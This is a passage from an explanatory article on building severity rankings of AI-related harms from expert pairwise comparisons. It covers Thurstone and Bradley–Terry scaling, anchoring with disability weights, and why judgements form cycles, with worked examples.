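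For 24 harms, that would mean only 120 answers from the whole panel. At least 156 of the 276 pairs would have no answer, and most of the others would have only one. That is too few to calculate meaningful majority margins or see whether the majorities form a cycle. Having nine experts judge every pair would take 2,484 comparisons. A panel that wants to look for cycles therefore needs either a shorter list of harms or far more data than a panel that only wants a scale.

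### Adaptive selection

An adaptive design uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. It usually pairs items of similar strength, because the answer is harder to predict and so gives more information. If a model predicts that 95% of experts would judge an epidemic worse than a misdirected email, asking an expert to compare them yields about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for an evenly balanced pair. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) describes Adaptive Comparative Judgement, a scheme proposed by Alastair Pollitt, formerly of Cambridge Assessment, and likens it to a Swiss tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar records.

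More elaborate rules look one step ahead and choose the pair whose answer should improve the whole ranking most. In simulations by Jayasinghe and colleagues, choosing the most uncertain pair recovered the ranking best when judges were fairly consistent, but one of the look-ahead rules did better when their answers were very noisy.

The danger is that adaptive selection can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Essay researchers usually report scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variance in the scores is real:

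reliability = (variance of scores − average squared error) / variance of scores

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that an adaptive design can give a reliability estimate above 0.8 even when the answers are random. If experts answered by tossing coins, some harms would win their first few comparisons by luck, and the program would match them with other lucky winners. The winner of the next comparison would get credit for beating a strong opponent, even though that opponent had also won by luck. The scores would spread out, and the reliability formula would count the spread as real variance.

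Adaptive designs also inflate reliability with real judges. In a later trial with English exam essays, an adaptive design gave a reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after correction for the inflation. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, though sympathetic to the method, acknowledges that the adaptive component had a problem. One safeguard is to choose some pairs at random throughout, as Jayasinghe and colleagues do. A cautious organiser would also calculate reliability from a separate set of random pairs.

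### Sorting and best–worst scaling

Sorting saves questions by assuming that an expert who judges A worse than B and B worse than C would also judge A worse than C. Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, splits the list into halves, sorts each half, and merges them by repeatedly asking the expert to compare the worst remaining harm in each half. For 24 harms, this takes at most 89 questions, compared with 276 for asking about every pair. NIST had security experts order software vulnerabilities using a sorting tool.

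The program saves comparisons by inferring some answers from others, so it can miss inconsistent judgments. Suppose an expert judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. If the program asks about A and B and then B and C, it stops with the order A, B, C. If it asks about B and C and then C and A, it returns B, C, A. The expert's judgments are the same in both cases, and neither order reveals the cycle.

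Sorting would lose nothing on the nine-expert panel, though. Each of those experts has a transitive order, which the program would recover, and the majority cycle would still appear when the organiser combined the nine orders. But sorting can hide inconsistency in a single expert's judgments. Van Dorp recommends checking for this by counting each expert's circular triads, which are sets of three items where the expert ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. In van Dorp's example, nine experts compared nine types of ship and produced between 1 and 11 circular triads each, while someone answering at random would average 21. The check requires every expert to compare every pair.

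Best–worst scaling also gets more from each question. An expert who sees harms A, B, C and D and picks A as the most severe and D as the least has settled five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give the usual requirement as 1.5 to 2 sets of four per item, or 36 to 48 sets for 24 harms. A harm's score is the percentage of times experts picked it as the most severe minus the percentage of times they picked it as the least severe.

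The five pairs from one set are always consistent with each other, because the expert never answered them separately. A cycle can therefore appear only across different sets, where it is harder to spot. Reading four descriptions of disasters at once is also more work than reading two, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure that extra work.

Some methods choose pairs that are far apart. In *Stability of Ranking-Dependent Pair-Wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk (2026) study designs that start from a rough ranking and compare every item with only a few others, such as the top and bottom items. Using just those two takes 2n − 3 comparisons for n items, or 45 for 24 harms. They argue that experts make smaller errors when two items are far apart, which is plausible. But their experts also say how many times greater one item is than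 the other. If experts only said which harm was worse, they would probably choose an epidemic in all 23 of its comparisons, and the organiser would learn nothing from those answers about the middle of the list.

### Equal, or impossible to compare?

Many surveys force a choice. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) had human judges rank three AI outputs without ties, even when two were close. Forced answers on near ties may be almost random, and a few of them can create a cycle. The study also had judges label harmless outputs 0 and rank only the rest. This lets judges report that two items are both trivial, which they can't do with a bare comparison.

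If people can answer "equal", some do so much more often than others. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who used ties more tended to agree less with the group. Some of them may have been avoiding difficult choices, while others may have been more honest about when they couldn't tell two harms apart.

Experts should be able to answer "cannot compare" instead of recording a tie, because a partial order should leave incomparable harms unranked rather than treat them as equally severe. They should also have a separate "don't know" option, because another expert might know the answer.

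### What does "worse" mean?

The wording of the question determines what the ranking measures. Van Dorp describes a survey about ferries in which experts compared situations that differed in visibility, nearby traffic and the like, and marked whether "Situation 1 is worse" or "Situation 2 is worse". The analysts used the answers to estimate the relative probability of a collision. In a survey of AI harms, the same words would be meant to measure severity.

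The wording "more harmful" can also mislead. *HarmProfile* (2026) defines it for an AI judge as providing "more actionable dangerous information". That is sensible for comparing chatbot answers, but a precise guide to picking a lock could rank above a vague guide to making a pathogen. "More worrying" mixes likelihood with severity. One of the four experts who put the pathogen release first might still worry more about election disinformation, because elections are held every few years and the release may never happen.

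It would be better to ask, "Assume both events have happened as described. Which did more harm overall?" The first sentence removes likelihood from the comparison, but each expert must still decide how to weigh deaths against financial losses and violations of rights. Zhao and colleagues avoided a similar problem by asking about composition, colour and other qualities separately as well as overall. An organiser could likewise ask about each kind of harm separately, but someone would then have to decide how much each kind counts.

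## How do the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models produce a severity scale?

The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models use a panel's pairwise judgments to give each harm a severity score. Two harms get scores far apart if almost everyone on the panel judges the same one worse, and close together if the panel splits nearly evenly. Sorting the scores ranks the harms by severity.

### The seriousness of nineteen crimes

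One of the earliest scales of this kind ranked crimes. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone paired each of 19 offences with every other, making 171 pairs, and had 266 University of Chicago students underline the more serious offence in each. The students had a sheet of definitions and had to choose even if they were guessing. For example, 75.4% of them judged forgery more serious than bootlegging.

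Suppose 90% of people judge crime A worse than crime B, but only 55% judge B worse than crime C. Thurstone argued that A and B must then be further apart in seriousness than B and C. He applied this reasoning to all 171 percentages and produced a scale with vagrancy at the bottom and rape and homicide at the top. All four sex offences ranked above all the property offences. Thurstone pointed out that these were the students' opinions, which might be "quite wrong" by an objective standard.

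At the top of the scale, rape scores higher than homicide, even though 56% of the students judged homicide worse when they compared the two directly. An item's score depends on all its comparisons, and rape did better than homicide against the other 17 offences. Thurstone thought the discrepancy might be noise, which is reasonable because 266 students would split at least this unevenly about one time in 20 if opinion were evenly divided.

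About seventy years later, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same pairs and definitions to 260 college students. Homicide was now at the top, while bootlegging and seduction had fallen. Stone considered the two scales remarkably similar, but their correlation was only 0.51, so one set of scores accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. A severity scale describes the views of the people who made the comparisons, at the time they made them.

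### The law of comparative judgment

The theory behind the crime scale starts from the fact that people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* assumes that a person's impression of an item varies around an average each time they consider it. For harm i, the impressions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μi and standard deviation σi. An expert who compares harms i and j draws one impression of each and picks the harm with the larger impression.

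The difference between two such impressions also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is μi − μj, and its variance is σi² + σj² − 2rσiσj, where r is the correlation between the two impressions. The expert judges i worse whenever the difference is above zero, so

P(i worse than j) = Φ((μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj² − 2rσiσj))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. It is 0.5 at z = 0 and about 0.84 at z = 1. To build a scale, the analyst uses the share of answers that put i above j to calculate the gap between their means. If that share is 84%, the gap must be about one standard deviation of the difference.

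Thurstone used the formula to check the crime scale. Seduction had a score of 2.273 and a standard deviation of 0.438, while forgery had a score of 1.562 and a standard deviation of 0.613. With r set to zero, the gap of 0.711 is 0.94 times the standard deviation of the difference, so the formula predicts that about 83% of students would judge seduction worse, and 82% did. Some other predictions missed by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9.

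The full formula has too many unknowns to solve because every pair can have its own correlation. Thurstone therefore described five cases with different simplifying assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that all the standard deviations are equal and that the impressions are uncorrelated. The denominator is then √2σ for every pair and can serve as the unit of the scale, so the distance between two harms is the z that corresponds to the observed percentage.

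With more than two harms, the distances from different pairs won't agree exactly, so the analyst averages them. If z(i, j) estimates μi − μj, then the average of z(i, j) over every j on the list, with z(i, i) = 0, estimates how far harm i lies above the average harm. Thurstone's crime scores came from sums of this kind. Thurstone assumed equal standard deviations because the calculation by hand was otherwise too laborious, but conceded that this was not theoretically satisfactory. The later check estimated a separate standard deviation for each offence.

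A bigger assumption is hidden in the move from one person to a panel. The theory originally described one person who answers the same question many times, whereas each Chicago student answered once. The spread of impressions therefore includes differences of opinion between people. Thurstone considered a normal distribution a safe assumption as long as the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about some feature of the items. The nine-expert panel is split in just this way: four experts put the pathogen release first and three put it last. (Later models allow for experts who differ.)

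### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a simpler formula. Each harm i has a severity score θi, and

P(i worse than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

If two harms have equal scores, an expert is equally likely to judge either one worse. A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that an expert judges the higher-scoring harm worse, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

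The same model is often easier to handle with strengths, πi = exp(θi). The chance that an expert judges i worse than j is then πi / (πi + πj). Ernst Zermelo introduced this version in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Newman 2022, *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*). Only the ratios between strengths matter, so Newman fixes their geometric mean at 1. An item with a strength of 3 then has 3-to-1 odds of being judged worse than an average item.

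Suppose instead that the nine experts judge the pathogen release (A) worse than the grid attack (B) by 6 to 3, B worse than the election disinformation (C) by 6 to 3, and A worse than C by 7 to 2. These majorities are transitive. A wins 13 comparisons in all, B wins 9 and C wins 5.

The likelihood is the probability of these answers for a given set of strengths. If pAB is the model's chance that an expert judges A worse than B, the likelihood is

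pAB⁶(1 − pAB)³ × pBC⁶(1 − pBC)³ × pAC⁷(1 − pAC)²

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make this number as large as possible. Zermelo showed that repeating a simple update does this:

new πi = (wins of i) / (sum over every other j of nij / (πi + πj))

where nij is the number of times experts compared i with j. If every strength starts at 1, the new strength of A is 13 / (9/2 + 9/2) = 1.44. B's is 9/9 = 1 and C's is 5/9 = 0.56. Dividing all three by their geometric mean gives the first round in this table, and each later round repeats the calculation with the new values.

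| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.03 | 0.53 |
| Final | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The severity scores are the natural logarithms of the final strengths: 0.65 for A, 0 for B and −0.65 for C. They predict 5.9 votes for A over B, 5.9 for B over C and 7.1 for A over C, close to the actual 6, 6 and 7. The predicted votes for A add up to 13, its actual number of wins, because the likelihood reaches its maximum exactly when every item's expected wins equal its actual wins.

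The 27 answers are about 12 times as probable under these strengths as they would be if every expert had tossed a coin. This ratio probably overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the answers as independent even though they came from only nine people.

Zermelo's method can be slow on long lists. Newman rearranged the update, and in simulations with 1,000 items and 50,000 comparisons, his version took an average of 12 rounds, compared with about 1,270 for Zermelo's. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also describes Zermelo's method as reliable but slow. Either version would take a computer only a moment on a list of 24 harms.

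If experts can answer "equal", the models need a small addition. The simplest option is to count a tie as half a win for each item. Newman also describes a model by Roger Davidson that adds a parameter for how often ties happen. In this model, ties are most common between items of similar severity and become rare as the difference in severity grows.

### Infinite scores

The Bradley–Terry fit fails if an item wins every comparison. Suppose all nine experts judge A worse than both B and C. Raising A's score always makes those 18 answers more probable, so its best-fitting score is infinite. The best-fitting score for an item that loses every comparison is minus infinity.

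The same problem can affect a whole group of items. If every expert judges every biological hazard worse than every media hazard, the gap between the groups is infinite even if no single hazard wins all its comparisons. Finite scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, a rule often credited to the mathematician L. R. Ford. The example with the less awkward opinions meets this condition because each of the three harms beats each of the others at least twice.

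Unanimity is likely when a list mixes trivial harms with grave ones, such as a misdirected email and an epidemic. It is an even bigger problem for Thurstone's averaging method, where a single unanimous pair produces an infinite z. This happened in Trynes (1993), in which 78 students and army personnel in New Zealand compared ten crimes ranging from murder to cannabis possession. So many pairs had proportions at the limits of 0 or 1 that the study needed a special version of Case V for incomplete data.

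A common way to keep the scores finite is to add a prior, an assumption about the scores made before seeing the answers. Newman's prior is equivalent to giving each item one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against an average item. This creates a chain of wins between every pair of items, so finite scores always exist.

Suppose the experts judge A worse than B and C unanimously, and B worse than C by 6 to 3. With the prior, A's strength is about 9.3, B's is 0.56 and C's is 0.31. The model then gives a 94% chance that an expert would judge A worse than B, instead of 100%. The order is unchanged, but the size of A's lead depends heavily on the prior, because nine unanimous answers are consistent with a true probability of either 90% or 99.9%. An organisation that publishes such scores should say which prior it used.

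### Does the choice of curve matter?

The normal and logistic curves give nearly the same results for most panels. With suitable scaling, the two curves always differ by less than one percentage point. Applying Case V to the 6–3, 6–3 and 7–2 votes gives scores of 0.40, 0 and −0.40. Multiplying these by about 1.64 gives the Bradley–Terry scores, and the two models' predicted votes differ by no more than a tenth of a vote.

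The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models differ in the tails of their curves. If two harms are 6 units apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, about one expert in 400 should judge the milder one worse. Under Thurstone's normal curve, scaled to match, the chance is about one in 4,700. A single expert who judges a misdirected email worse than an epidemic can therefore reduce the estimated gap between them more under the Thurstone model. The Bradley–Terry model is usually easier to compute, which may be reason enough to choose it.

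A good fit to either model doesn't show that the scale is meaningful, because the fit can be near-perfect whether the experts share a clear order or have no common order. In the documentation for a Thurstone scaling program, Revelle reports practically perfect fit for a set of random orders. Random answers split nearly evenly on every pair, so a scale that places all the items close together predicts them well. The program's fit statistic compares the squared errors with the squared proportions, so errors of a few percentage points barely lower it when the proportions are near 50%.

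### Transitivity is built in

The definition of transitivity for a single expert's answers needs adjusting when the answers are probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if A is more likely than not to beat B, and B to beat C, then A is more likely than not to beat C. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

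The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. If θA is above θB, and θB is above θC, then θA − θC is the sum of θA − θB and θB − θC, so it is larger than either. A larger gap means a higher probability. The same proof works for Thurstone's Case V.

Thurstone's full formula, with unequal standard deviations, guarantees only the weak version of transitivity. The harm with the higher mean always wins a majority, so the majority results follow the order of the means. But suppose A has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 3 because opinions about it vary widely, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. If the impressions are uncorrelated, A beats B 51% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 64% of the time.

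A true majority cycle breaks even the weak version. To match the nine-expert panel from the first section, A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, and no three numbers can do that. The fit to such data still produces scores, but they must contradict at least one of the majorities. (In a small panel, a cycle can also arise by chance when the underlying probabilities are transitive.)

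Sensible judgements can violate strong transitivity without any cycle. Suppose nine experts compare two pathogen releases that are identical except that one kills 100 people and the other kills 101. All nine will judge the second worse. If only five of the nine judge each release worse than a long blackout, their views are still coherent, because one more death is clearly worse but hardly affects the hard comparison between deaths and a blackout.

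The Bradley–Terry model can't represent those views. If both releases are nearly level with the blackout, the releases must have nearly equal scores, but the experts' unanimous vote that the larger release is more severe than the smaller one requires their scores to be far apart. The larger release wins 14 comparisons, the blackout 8 and the smaller release 5. Because each pair is compared nine times, the fitted scores follow the same order as the wins. The blackout therefore ranks above the smaller release, although five of the nine experts judged the blackout less severe.

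Thurstone's full formula can handle two nearly identical releases, because impressions of them would be highly correlated and the standard deviation of the difference between those impressions would be very small. Case V sets the correlation to zero, so it cannot make this adjustment. An organiser can avoid most of the problem by keeping near-duplicates off the list.

### What the scores mean

As the same example shows, a difference in scores measures how consistently experts rank one item as worse than another, not how much worse it is. Experts can agree unanimously about a tiny difference in harm, such as one death in a hundred, and disagree about an enormous one if it involves different kinds of harm. The scores indicate how much worse one item is only if agreement rises steadily with the size of the difference, which is more plausible for a list of similar harms.

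A's strength of 1.92 is about 3.7 times C's 0.52, so the odds are about 3.7 to 1 that an expert judges the release worse than the disinformation. This doesn't mean that the release is 3.7 times as bad. The experts might all believe that the release, if it's worse at all, is a hundred times as bad.

The unit of the scale also depends on the judges. A careless panel will split more evenly on every pair than a careful panel with the same views, so its scores will be closer together. Weights for a safety test therefore need anchors or other outside information.

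### Anchoring a scale: the disability weights

Health researchers have faced this problem on a much larger scale. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury by adding the years lost to early death and the years lived in poor health. It multiplies the years lived with each condition by a disability weight, from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). A year lived with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as a fifth of a lost year.

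Earlier weights came largely from small groups of health professionals. For *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), Salomon, Vos and colleagues instead surveyed 13,902 members of the public in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people in poor health and said which person was healthier. A computer chose the pairs at random, and most respondents answered about 15 questions.

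Salomon and colleagues pooled 379,492 answers and fitted a probit regression, which is the normal-curve model with equal standard deviations. Each country's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except Bangladesh's, at 0.75. But the scores had no zero and no fixed unit, so the researchers needed another kind of question to place death on the scale.

Some of the online respondents compared health programmes. In the version described in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015), one programme prevents 1,000 people from getting a rapidly fatal illness, and the other prevents between 1,500 and 10,000 people from getting a lifelong condition that isn't fatal. If respondents are evenly divided when the second programme helps 5,000 people, then 5,000 cases of the condition are as bad as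 1,000 deaths, and the condition's weight is 1,000/5,000 = 0.2.

The 2012 survey asked these questions about only 30 conditions. The researchers used the answers to estimate weights for those 30. They then fitted a straight line relating the comparison scores to the weights, after a logarithmic transformation that keeps weights between 0 and 1, and applied it to all 220 conditions. Acute schizophrenia received the highest weight, 0.76, followed by severe multiple sclerosis at 0.71. Mild anaemia received 0.005. From the weights, but not from the comparison scores, we can conclude, for example, that 200 years with mild anaemia are about as bad as losing one year of life.

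A later round showed how much the weights depend on the descriptions. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, combined the earlier answers with those of 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. The first description of complete hearing loss left out its social effects, and adding difficulties with communicating and relating to other people raised its weight from 0.033 to 0.215. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal injury below the neck raised its weight from 0.047 to 0.296. The models can't correct for a missing consequence, so a panel ranking AI harms would need equally complete descriptions of each harm.

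Salomon and colleagues also tested how consistent people were. Of 7,810 people who saw the same pair at the start and end of the survey, 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The pooled scores were much steadier than the individual answers. For the 185 conditions in both rounds, the correlation between old and new weights was 0.992, although some of that agreement comes from the new round reusing the old data and anchoring. The scores also hardly changed when the question specified that both conditions would last a week instead of a lifetime (correlation 0.981). This is evidence that people can judge severity separately from duration when the question holds duration equal.

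In the four-country survey, Haagsma and colleagues found that the anchoring questions worked less well than the comparisons. Raising the number of people helped by the second programme from 1,500 to 10,000 made respondents only 12 to 19 percentage points more likely to choose it. Many may have been answering at random. The researchers dropped the new anchors and fitted their scores to the 2010 weights. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* similarly took its anchors from the 2013 round, so its weights don't reflect how the Dutch public compares illness with death. The old anchors were still in use in the 2021 round, where *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* describes weights derived from these surveys.

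For AI harms, the equivalent question would be how many grid attacks like B would do as much harm as one pathogen release like A. If the experts settle on ten, B is a tenth as severe as A. Experts might answer such questions better than the public. The online respondents in the 2012 study gave more discriminating answers than the later European sample, and 93% of them had higher education, compared with about a quarter of the Europeans. But they had volunteered for the survey, so their interest in the subject may also explain the difference.

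Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, tried to avoid separate anchoring questions by including "full health" and "being dead" among the items to compare. This is simpler for respondents but risks infinite scores. Almost everyone should judge a person in full health healthier than a person with any illness, so the position of the full-health anchor depends on a few unusual or careless answers.

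Even two studies that use the full method can produce different weights. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* surveyed 37,318 people with both comparisons and anchoring questions. Its weights correlated highly with those of the 2013 round, but the weights for 55 of the 226 shared conditions differed by more than a factor of two. Differences that large might not matter to someone who only wants to know which conditions are worst, but they would double or halve the estimated burden of those conditions.

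## Why do severity judgements form cycles?

The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models cannot reproduce a cycle, so an organiser who finds one needs to know its cause. An expert may have made a mistake, or may have thought about deaths in one comparison and lasting damage in another. The experts may each be consistent but disagree with one another. The descriptions may also be so vague that each harm covers a range of outcomes. Collecting more answers should remove a cycle caused by mistakes, but it would only confirm one caused by disagreement.

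### Random error

An expert who tosses a coin for every answer produces a cycle on a quarter of all sets of three harms, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. An expert with a definite order in mind produces fewer cycles. If each answer follows that order with probability p, the chance of a cycle among any three harms is p(1 − p). *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) uses this formula as an example. With p = 0.9, the chance is 9%. A list of 24 harms contains 2,024 sets of three, so even this fairly careful expert would produce about 182 cycles.

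People make most of their errors when comparing harms of similar severity, and these errors create fewer cycles. If one answer in a perfectly consistent set is reversed, each harm ranked between the two being compared forms a three-harm cycle with them. If the two are adjacent in the order, the reversal creates no cycles and the result is another consistent order. On a list of 24 harms, one wrong key press on the top and bottom items creates 22 three-harm cycles, and correcting that answer removes them all.

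Errors can also create a cycle in a panel's majorities. If nine experts can't tell three harms apart and guess on every pair, the majorities will form a cycle a quarter of the time. The usual remedy is to collect more answers. If the votes stay close to even, the harms are probably about equally severe, and the organiser should let experts answer "equal".

### Switching between attributes

An expert can also produce a cycle by following a sensible rule without error. Suppose an expert judges harms mainly by deaths but knows that the estimates are rough. When two death tolls differ by more than 100, the expert picks the harm with more deaths. Otherwise the expert treats the tolls as equal and picks the harm that takes longer to put right.

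| Harm caused by a faulty AI control system | Deaths | Years to put right |
|---|---|---|
| Water poisoning | 200 | 6 |
| Refinery explosion | 300 | 4 |
| Rail collision | 400 | 2 |

The poisoning is worse than the explosion, and the explosion is worse than the collision, because in each pair the death tolls are too close to tell apart and the first takes longer to recover from. But the collision is worse than the poisoning because it kills 200 more people.

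The psychologist Amos Tversky described this kind of rule in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) and looked for people who used it. He offered Harvard students pairs of gambles from a set that ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the payoff as a number but the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a disc, so small differences in the chance were hard to see. Tversky expected some students to choose by payoff when the chances were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. After a trial session with 18 students, he selected eight who seemed to do this, and each of them chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks.

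Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and for five of them the cycles were beyond what chance would explain, according to Tversky's test. One student chose the gamble with the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15% of the choices between the two extremes.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected the students likely to form cycles, 15 out of 36, and fitted the gaps between applicants to each student's threshold. About 31% of the sets of three applicants formed cycles, close to the 30% expected under the switching rule and well above the 20% expected if the students' underlying preferences had been transitive. None of the students had noticed the cycles. When shown them, one student said "I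 must have made a mistake somewhere", but called the rule a reasonable way to choose.

People can end up in a cycle even if they never ignore an attribute. Suppose an expert compares two harms one attribute at a time, gives points for each difference, and adds up the points. The expert judges x worse than y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0

where uᵢ(x) is how bad x is on attribute i, and φᵢ converts a difference on that attribute into points. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this method is certain to avoid cycles only if the points are strictly proportional to the difference on every attribute. An expert who gives a gap twice as large less than twice the points will contradict themselves on some possible set of harms.

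An organiser can reduce cycles by spacing the items further apart. When Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, the number of students who showed the pattern fell from 13 to 6 out of 36. Layout may matter too. Tversky argued that people who see the options one at a time tend to form an overall impression of each, which always gives a transitive order, while a display arranged by attribute encourages them to compare attribute by attribute. If that is right, presenting two harms in a table with deaths, costs and recovery times side by side could make cycles more likely.

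### Changing one's mind

Tversky's students may have had transitive preferences that changed from one question to the next. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) makes this case with the example of an academic who always meets a student at the nearer of two places. The academic teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Over a term, the academic picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. These totals form a cycle, although each day the academic ranks the three places consistently by distance. The severity judgements of an expert who thinks mainly about deaths in one session and about democracy in the next could form a cycle in the same way.

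Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test for something other than a cycle in the majority choices. If every answer comes from some transitive order, however often the order changes, then for any three items

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The limit holds because no single order can exceed it. An order that puts x over y and y over z must also put x over z, so it contributes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and every other order contributes 1 or less. The academic stays within the limit, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z only 70% of the time exceeds it, with 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though their majority choices give the order x, y, z.

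By this test, the choices of six of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limit, but only one student's did so by more than chance would explain. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated versions of the original gambles and two new sets. Only one student failed the test, on two of the three sets. Their simulations suggest that the test had about a 77% chance of detecting a typical departure from transitivity, so it probably didn't miss many.

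Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive, because, as Regenwetter and colleagues concede, a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. But Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) reached a similar conclusion to theirs using a different method in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. They gave Tversky's gambles to hundreds of people, and very few repeated an intransitive pattern. An organiser who finds a cycle in one expert's answers should therefore suspect a slip or a change of emphasis before suspecting that the expert follows a fixed rule that produces cycles. This evidence applies only indirectly to harms, because a gamble has two obvious attributes while a disaster has many, which gives experts more opportunities to switch between them.

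### Consistent experts who disagree

In the nine-expert example, the majorities form a cycle only because the three camps disagree (Condorcet's paradox). No expert makes a mistake or changes their mind, so asking the questions again would produce the same votes. The organiser needs either a rule for combining the experts' rankings or a decision about how much weight to give deaths relative to damage to government.

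The limit used by Regenwetter and colleagues also applies to a panel if the same experts judge every pair. If nine experts are all transitive, the number who judge A worse than B plus the number who judge B worse than C, minus the number who judge A worse than C, can't exceed nine. The nine-expert panel gives 6 + 7 − 4 = 9, which is exactly the limit. If the panel had instead judged A worse than B by 8 to 1, B worse than C by 8 to 1, and C worse than A by 5 to 4, the total would be 8 + 8 − 4 = 12. The organiser could then conclude from the vote totals alone that at least three experts had given cyclic answers themselves.

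### Harms with a range of outcomes

Cycles can appear even when everyone agrees and severity has only one dimension. Suppose three hazards could each turn out in three equally likely ways, with these death tolls in thousands:

- P: 2, 4 or 9
- Q: 1, 6 or 8
- R: 3, 5 or 7

All three have a mean of 5. If the outcomes are independent, each pair of hazards has nine equally likely combinations of outcomes. P kills more people than Q in five of them, when P kills 2 or 4 and Q kills 1, and whenever P kills 9. Q kills more than R in five, when Q kills 6 and R kills 3 or 5, and whenever Q kills 8. R kills more than P in five, when R kills 3 and P kills 2, and when R kills 5 or 7 and P kills 2 or 4. So P is worse than Q, Q is worse than R, and R is worse than P, each with probability 5/9. An expert who correctly works out which hazard in each pair would probably be worse will always give cyclic answers.

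Thurstone's model rules out such cycles only because it assumes normal distributions. That assumption may not hold for real harms, which often have a small chance of a very large toll. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) gave people lotteries designed around the same idea, known as the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox, and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices.

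The same three hazards can also divide a panel. Each expert may simplify the task by picturing a single outcome for every hazard, as in this table (tolls in thousands):

| Outcome pictured | Worst | Second | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest toll | P (9) | Q (8) | R (7) |
| The middle toll | Q (6) | R (5) | P (4) |
| The lowest toll | R (3) | P (2) | Q (1) |

If four experts picture the highest toll, three the middle and two the lowest, they vote 6–3 for P over Q, 7–2 for Q over R, and 5–4 for R over P. The nine-expert panel cast the same votes because its members had different values. Here the experts share the same values and facts, and the cycle comes entirely from how the hazards are described. Specifying one outcome for each hazard would remove the cycle. So would asking the experts to compare average tolls, which are equal for all three hazards.

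### Counting cycles

A cycle can involve four or more harms, but if an expert has judged every pair, any longer cycle always contains a cycle of three. It is therefore enough to count the cycles of three, or circular triads. The count needs only the number of wins for each harm. In a transitive set of three, exactly one harm beats both of the others, while in a circular triad none does. A harm with aᵢ wins beats both others in aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2 sets of three, written C(aᵢ, 2). Adding these up gives the number of transitive sets, and the rest are circular:

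T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(aᵢ, 2)

Here C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of sets of three harms in a list of n. In the following example, one expert has judged five harms. A 1 means the expert judged the row's harm worse than the column's.

| | V | W | X | Y | Z | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| X | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 2 |
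| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

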